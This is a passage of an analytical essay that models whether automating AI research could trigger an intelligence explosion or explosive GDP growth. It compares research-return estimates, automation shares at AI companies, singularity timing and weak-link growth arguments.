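| Compute needed to train vision models | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The first estimate is the closest to the quantity used in the growth model, since AI researchers use chips to run AI models rather than train them. But it is based on the prices of a few AI models over less than two years. The last estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues' work on scale-dependent algorithms. Leaving out this last estimate would raise the average result from 1.07 to 1.26.

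The choice of whose work to count matters even more. Efficiency returns would be about 4.4 if the relevant researchers were the whole sector's staff, growing by 23% a year, and about 0.8 if experimental compute also counted as a research input.

Capability returns are 3.45 at Tadepalli's central values, which include σ = 0.61. Each doubling of cumulative research input divides the human share of tasks by about 2.5 and raises the ceiling on research effort 11-fold. If the number of suitable people shrank in proportion to the remaining tasks, capability returns would fall to 2.1, still well above the threshold.

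To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from ranges based on published evidence.

| | At central values | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both returns exceed one in 49% of the draws, so AI progress accelerates in about half of them. Only capability returns exceed one in another 37%, and only efficiency returns do in 7%. The median for capability returns is well below 3.45 because the ranges for σ and task lengths extend much further below their central values than above.

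The 49% is the share of combinations that pass, not the probability of an intelligence explosion, and it depends on the ranges and weights that Tadepalli chose. For example, σ ranges from 0 to 0.83, although nobody has estimated how well AI labour substitutes for people across research tasks. The inputs also cover different periods. The staff growth figures mostly cover the period since late 2022, the estimate from prices covers April 2024 to November 2025, and the training estimates go back to 2012.

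The model doesn't include experimental compute, and a shortage of experiments could stop an explosion that the model allows. Tadepalli also doesn't consider full automation of AI research. The model would treat AI with much better judgement than any human researcher only as an efficiency gain on the tasks that use judgement, which could understate its effect. A true probability of an explosion would have to account for all three, and they could change it in different directions.

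The comparison between the two returns is somewhat more reliable. Efficiency returns are lower in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, whereas learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. If the model is roughly right, this suggests that the number of AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run is a more likely obstacle to an explosion than the tasks those researchers can't do.

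### How fast automation has to be

The paper by Davidson and colleagues on explosive growth gives a related condition for any sector where σ is below one. As in the earlier race between automation and abundance, adding AI labour without automating more tasks lowers the value of AI's contribution relative to people's. To prevent this, the ratio of human-only to automated tasks, (1−f)/f, must fall at least 1−σ times as fast as AI labour per person, X/L, grows.

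For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and AI labour per person doubles every year. The ratio must then fall by a factor of 2^0.5 each year, or about 29%. If people and AI each start with half of the tasks, the share that only people can do must fall to 41% after one year, 15% after five and 3% after ten.

| σ | Required annual fall if AI labour per person doubles | If it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38% | 80% |
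| 0.5 | 29% | 68% |
| 0.61 | 24% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 37% |

The faster companies add AI labour, the faster they must automate new tasks to keep that labour equally useful. With σ = 0.5, if AI labour per person grew 100-fold in six months, as the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal AI coding did, the ratio would have to fall by 90% over the same period.

Progress can accelerate even if this target isn't met. Once AI can do most tasks in Tadepalli's model, meeting it requires capability returns at least as high as efficiency returns. If they are lower, the tasks left to people determine the pace. With efficiency returns of 2 and capability returns of 1.5, for instance, AI labour would steadily lose value relative to human labour, but AI progress would still speed up.

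### What still needs people

The most direct evidence on the human share comes from Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site, the company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into 378 categories, and Claude models rated how automated each category was. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

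Taken at face value, the ratio of work that Claude didn't lead to work that it did fell from more than 99 to about 2.8 in six months, a drop of at least 97%. With σ = 0.5, that would be fast enough to keep up with a 1,200-fold increase in AI labour per person.

But the result depends on how much autonomy counts as automation. Claude did at least a collaborator's share of more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. In the task model, an automated task needs no human labour, so by the strictest reading f was still zero in August. The ratings also come from the same family of models that did the work, which is another reason to treat the 26% cautiously.

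People seem to play a larger role at Google DeepMind. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

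The 88% counts code changes and the 26% covers all research and development, so the two aren't directly comparable. Neither measures how much time people spend. A code change that used to take a person a day and now takes ten minutes of their attention still counts among the 88%.

This partial help seems to matter a great deal. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If AI helped only with tasks that it led, and led less than 1% of them until February, the ceiling with σ = 0.5 would have limited the speed-up to 2% until then. Even a share of 26% would limit it to 1.8-fold. More chips and better human ideas may explain some of the difference, but a model that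 divides tasks into those AI can do and those it can't probably misses much of AI's current contribution.

AI is weakest at the tasks that scarce experts are paid to do. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much weaker at deciding which goals are worth pursuing. In one recurring test, where the goal and the measure of success are fixed in advance, models speed up code that trains a small AI model. Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026, whereas a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one.

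In a more open-ended project, Claude agents worked on how a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses.

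Epoch AI's InnovationEval covers more of the research process. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method lets an AI system teach itself from its previous mistakes. The models' best attempt achieved 15% of that method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is early evidence from a single invention, and most human researchers would presumably also fail to match a particular published success. Still, it shows that success on tasks with fixed goals doesn't yet fully carry over to finding new methods.

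Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that existing benchmarks mainly test software engineering and neglect coming up with ideas and deciding which to try. An estimate of f based on such benchmarks will tend to be too high if the neglected tasks are the slowest to automate.

AI judgement also seems to be improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the AI's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, this doesn't show that the model's judgement is better than theirs. The improvement over five months is more informative than either percentage.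 If it continues, even choosing what to study may eventually be automated.

Automation also creates new work for people. Chan and colleagues expect human effort to shift towards checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly, and Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes. If checking a piece of work takes 5% as long as doing it, a researcher who only checks can oversee at most 20 times what one person produces, no matter how many chips the company has or how many other tasks AI can do.

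To raise that limit, companies would have to review less of the work or let AI do more of the reviewing. Anthropic already has a Claude model check every proposed change to its code. The company calculated that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, so people or better automated reviewers would have had to find the rest.

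## What the assumptions imply for growth rates and takeoff speed

A forecast of explosive growth from AI usually combines three claims: growth accelerates without limit in some model, the acceleration will come soon, and faster AI progress will raise the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. People can accept one of these claims and reject another. Moll and Imas (*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, 2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, yet they suggest 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline for economic growth over the next 10 to 15 years.

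### How soon the models reach infinity

The explosion thresholds of Davidson and colleagues determine whether growth explodes in their model, but not when, so they ran simulations to estimate dates. The table shows the simulated dates alongside the sum from their explosion condition, which is the number of further doublings of effective compute that each doubling produces.

| Work that AI takes over | Further doublings from each doubling | Time to singularity |
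|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | About 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | About 9 years |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | About 6 years |

The software case reaches infinity soonest, even though its sum is lower than in the 20% case. This is probably because software already improves much faster than chips, so a loop that runs mainly through software is faster.

Starting growth rates therefore matter as much as the threshold. If software, hardware and general technology all initially improved half as fast, each singularity would take about twice as long to arrive, though the thresholds would be the same.

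The simulations also leave out bottlenecks, which could soon end the explosion in the 20% case if tasks are complements and automation stalls. The dates are best read as the timing if nothing important runs short.

Even a gentle acceleration can reach infinity fairly soon. In the earlier software loop with r = 1.2 and λ = 1, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. If the first takes one unit of time, all of them together take

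1 + 0.89 + 0.89² + 0.89³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.89) ≈ 9.1

Infinitely many doublings take about nine times as long as the first one. The model therefore reaches infinity in about nine years if the first doubling takes a year, or about three years if it takes four months. The first six doublings take up about half of that time, and growth still looks fairly ordinary during them.

### A tenfold pace within 17 months

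In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) address the more practical question of how long it would take for AI progress to become ten times as fast as it is now. The paper's 22 authors include Davidson and Samuel Hammond, who had earlier criticised forecasts of explosive economic growth.

They assume that AI does all AI research and that the stock of chips is fixed. For the research equation, they average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies its growth rate by 2^(1.40−1.01), or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. A tenfold pace requires about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. They take 4.5 months for the first, based on a recent estimate of how quickly better software alone doubles the efficiency of training.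 Nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

λ is the least reliable number here, since Ho and Whitfill themselves consider values above one unrealistic. The table repeats the calculation with lower values of λ, keeping r at 1.39.

| λ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenfold pace after | Infinity after |
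|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 76% | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 82% | 23 months | 26 months |
| 0.4 | 93% | 55 months | 61 months |

With λ at 0.4, the default in Epoch AI's *GATE* model, the same returns to research give a tenfold pace after four and a half years instead of one and a half. The time also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If software efficiency triples each year, as several estimates suggest, it first doubles in 7.6 months, and reaching a tenfold pace takes 29 months instead of 17.

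On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump when AI takes over research, which could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. If AI matched expert researchers while using as many tokens per task as it does today, the company could have the equivalent of 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. How much research sped up would depend on the resources the AI researchers had to share, especially chips for experiments.

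Training data could also run short. Companies have relied heavily on text from the internet, and its supply is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed, which makes data more or less a reproducible input. In biology, the feedback may have to come from physical experiments, so data could remain scarce there for much longer.

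Forecasters have been more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20% chance of effective compute growing three times as fast by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, was 8%. Both groups answered before most of the recent progress in automating research.

### Acceleration without a singularity

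All of these dates come from equations in which the growth rate is proportional to some power of technology. In such equations, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this is a feature of the chosen formula and not of accelerating growth in general. His main counterexample is

dA/dt = A·log A

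The growth rate here is log A, which rises without limit as A increases. Each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas in the usual equation it multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor. After n doublings, the growth rate is roughly proportional to n, so the nth doubling takes about 1/n as long as the first. The total time is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., a sum that grows slowly but has no upper limit. A therefore eventually passes every level but is finite at every date. It grows as a double exponential, so its logarithm grows exponentially.

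The table compares the two patterns when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Number of doublings | Time if each takes 11% less than the last | Time if the nth takes 1/n as long as the first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 months | 35 months |
| 100 | 109 months | 62 months |
| 1,000 | 109 months | 90 months |
| 1,000,000 | 109 months | 173 months |

The pattern with no singularity is ahead for more than 1,000 doublings, far more than any real technology could undergo. Knowing whether a model has a singularity therefore helps little in predicting how fast progress would be over a realistic number of doublings.

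Ord suggests that AI progress could follow A·log A if A measures the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as that number grows, in proportion to its logarithm. He concedes that this is a narrow case, because duplicated work or increasingly difficult ideas could easily push growth below A·log A.

Ord's other argument is harder to rebut. AI can't improve continuously, because someone or something has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles can happen by any date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so no singularity is possible, however large the improvements become.

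For example, suppose A starts at 1 and each cycle adds A². In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity in the time of a single cycle. With separate cycles, A is 2 after the first, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after the fifth. That is much faster than exponential growth, but every value is finite.

A singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, as they would if each took half as long as the last. Ord cites a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and computer speed reaches infinity after four years. If the nth doubling instead took 1/n as long as the first, computer speed would keep growing but would never reach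 infinity in a finite time.

Real cycles range from seconds, for changing the software tools around a model, to decades, for replacing the machines that print chips. The fastest cycles improve only a small part of the whole, and Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly if nothing else changes. He thinks that in a plausible explosion, growth would start at today's exponential rate, speed up as AI shortened the cycles, settle into a much faster exponential once the cycles could get no shorter, and level off near some limit on what AI can do.

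In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, but Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can last three months or more. To keep to that schedule, companies would have to get several doublings out of each run or improve existing models without retraining them, both of which are possible to some extent. If every cycle took three months and quadrupled efficiency, software would become 256 times as efficient each year, but growth would be exponential, so its rate would stay constant rather than increase.

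Time is in this sense the scarcest input, because spending can't produce more of it. The replication argument doesn't help either, since a second laboratory can train a second model but can't make the first one finish training sooner.

### Why an acceleration might fade

Progress could also speed up for a while and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time, from self-sustaining acceleration, which requires only that AI progress is speeding up now and would be speeding up even without more people or compute.

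Their models trace a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. In the notation used here, acceleration sustains itself if

r × (proportional gain in research effort per capability point) × (capability points per proportional gain in efficiency) > 1

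The calculation assumes that r is 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. On Epoch AI's capability index, a model gains about 6.5 points when its effective compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The threshold is therefore a 1/6.5, or about 15%, increase in research effort per point. A rough estimate of the actual increase, based on what Anthropic's engineers reported, is 9%.

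Uncertainty about r alone is large enough to reverse the conclusion. If r were 0.83, as in the chess data, the threshold would be about 19%. With Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models, it would be about 8%, and the reported gains would already be enough. Those gains are probably exaggerated, though, so this doesn't show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

Even if the product rises above one, it may not stay there. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, and A1 and A2 measure how efficiently each uses compute. Their costs add up, so total efficiency A follows

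1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If AI speeds up only the process that uses 90% of the compute, total efficiency can rise at most tenfold, however good AI becomes at that process. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves whatever is easy to test, after which further gains depend on progress on the rest. The formula is a CES function with σ = 0.5, so the part of the software that AI doesn't improve limits efficiency in the same way that scarce land limits output.

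Some parts also have little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's maximum speed, even a perfect version can only double that speed.

AI might also improve mainly at skills that are of little use outside AI research. The loop requires only the narrow skills that improve algorithms, and these are often easy to practise because a computer can check the results. Most of the economy depends on broader skills, which may require data that AI systems can't generate. In that case, AI research could accelerate sharply while AI became more useful in hospitals or on building sites only at its old pace. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they accept that a narrow system might discover something of general value, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

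Reinvested revenue can sustain the feedback loop when better algorithms alone can't. More capable AI earns more, and companies can spend the income on chips and data. This doesn't require the economy to grow faster, because a single company's revenue can triple in a year while GDP hardly changes. But the size of the economy would eventually limit this spending, and AI progress would then depend on how much AI had raised economic growth.

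### Weak links

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*), argues that AI will raise economic growth slowly because production contains many "weak links", essential tasks that hold back everything else. This means that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one.

冷眸 (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of the article, gives the central calculation. With σ = 0.5, suppose that some tasks earn a share s of income and machines make their output unlimited, while the output of all other tasks stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of

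1/(1 − s)

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would by itself make the country only about 2% richer.

This formula lets us compare growth forecasts. Moll and Imas suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before naming a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6%. The table shows how much of the economy AI would have to transform in 15 years to reach such levels if σ is 0.5 and everything else keeps adding 2% a year.

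| Average growth | GDP after 15 years | Share of tasks if nobody changes jobs | Share if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 2 times as high | 33% | 18% |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 68% | 43% |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 87% | 63% |
| 30% | 51 times | 97% | 84% |

The last column treats all income as wages, so it overstates how much moving workers would help. Both columns assume that machines provide unlimited amounts of the automated work, which would take an enormous number of chips and robots. Even with these generous assumptions, growth of 4–5% would already be a very large effect, and growth of 30% is plausible within 15 years only if AI can do nearly everything. A lower σ makes fast growth harder. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, the two shares needed for 10% growth rise to 93% and 55%.

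History gives some support to the idea. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Jones points out that computers are now almost 100 million times as powerful as the best ones of the 1970s, but economists are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to choose a model and decide which hypothesis to test. He also thinks growth might have slowed without each new technology, so AI could be transformative and still leave growth at 2%.

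Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with the same improvements in machines. When the list of automated tasks is fixed, the tasks that people still do soon limit the gains from better machines. This is what we would expect if σ is well below one, but the estimate is partly circular, because their model sets σ below one from the start. The estimate also relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step that Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

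In the simulation, automation produces ideas, and ideas lead to more automation, so growth speeds up for at least the next 50 years.

| Assumption about AI | Result in the March 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Automation continues as in American business since 1950 | Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| The whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |

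In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines take over the last weak links, which takes more than 30 years even in the fast case. The difference from the six-year simulation comes largely from σ, which equals one in the simulation.

The draft says its numbers may change, and other readers report different ones. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), written earlier that March, quotes 4% more output by 2040 and an explosion that might be detectable only after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July blog post, describes a fastest scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. These figures may refer to different scenarios as well as different drafts, but they leave little reason to trust any particular date.

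Coey attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers mainly to weak links. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mostly about timing, because he thinks automation will come much sooner than they allow for. Both positions are compatible with the same σ. If machines can do every task by 2035, human labour stops being a scarce input then, and it no longer matters how badly the economy would have coped without it.

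### The case for 4–5% growth

People who work in AI often expect growth much higher than 5% a year. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on growth of 10–15% a year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30%, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on an economy that repeatedly doubles in the 2030s. But according to Moll and Imas, growth in Anthropic's own economic model stays well within single digits in the "modest" and "substantial" scenarios and reaches double digits only in the "extreme" scenario.

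Moll and Imas agree that nothing in growth theory rules out such rates. A standard textbook model can produce them with harmless-looking numbers once capital replaces labour. Their objection is that growth above 10% within 10 to 15 years requires five conditions to hold at once:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
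- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- Automated research makes technology itself grow explosively.

The second condition is most closely tied to scarce inputs. As in Baumol's account of farming, spending may shift away from things that automation makes cheap and towards things that still need human attention, awkward physical work or scarce materials. This is the weak-links argument applied to consumer demand.

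The first and last conditions are also partly about scarcity, since both depend on how soon machines can replace workers and researchers. The other two are not, because an economy could have plenty of chips, robots and land and still grow slowly if firms didn't expect customers or if cyberattacks kept shutting down its computers. Constant returns to scale describes how much an economy can produce from its inputs, but doesn't guarantee that those inputs will be used.

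The five conditions are not independent, so requiring all of them may be less demanding than it sounds. For example, AI good enough to automate most of the economy would probably also be good at research. Moll and Imas also limit their conclusion in time, making no claim about 2080 or 2100. They have bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, a safer position than their written claim that rates above 10% are extremely unlikely.

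Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives a similar reading of Jones's article. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% a year in the longer run if AI automates almost all of the weak links.

Economic statistics so far show little sign of AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. This is consistent with a slow start, but it is weak evidence about what more capable AI would do, because the executives were judging systems they had already used.

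### What the pace of AI progress shows so far

AI is clearly improving quickly, but the evidence that its progress is accelerating varies by measure. The time horizons that METR tracks used to double about every seven months, and Chan and colleagues estimate that they have doubled about every three months since 2024. Assessments of individual companies also differ. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, while Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up.

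Part of the difference may come from the choice of scale. Ord points out that progress in chess programs looks steady on the Elo scale but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A time horizon resembles the average time a machine runs before it fails, so it goes to infinity as AI approaches perfect reliability on the kind of task tested, even though the AI may still be bad at other things. A shrinking doubling time could therefore be partly a result of the measure.

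A month later, Google DeepMind's chief said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. That could be true even if the pace of progress is unchanged, as the company's report said. As ideas get harder to find, even a constant pace requires more and more research effort. AI could be supplying much of the increase, and without it progress might be slowing. An unchanged pace is therefore weaker evidence against the feedback loop than it seems, though it does suggest that the loop isn't yet strong enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of research.

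In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) sees no runaway acceleration in the data, though he accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects it to advance faster than almost any other technology. He argues that companies need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI as well, just to keep up the current pace. He estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong even to sustain itself.

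That gap is much larger than the one Cunningham and colleagues found, between 9% and 15%, even though Naam's chart of the loop draws on their model. With their threshold of 15%, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak means that each capability point currently raises research effort by only 1.5–3%. The 16 points that Claude models gained between early 2025 and spring 2026 would then multiply research effort by roughly 1.3 to 1.6, whereas Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity.

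The lower range is not absurd, given how uncertain the engineers' figure is. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he calls for better data. The most useful figure would be how much more research a company gets done with each new model when its staff and chips stay the same, which only the companies can measure.
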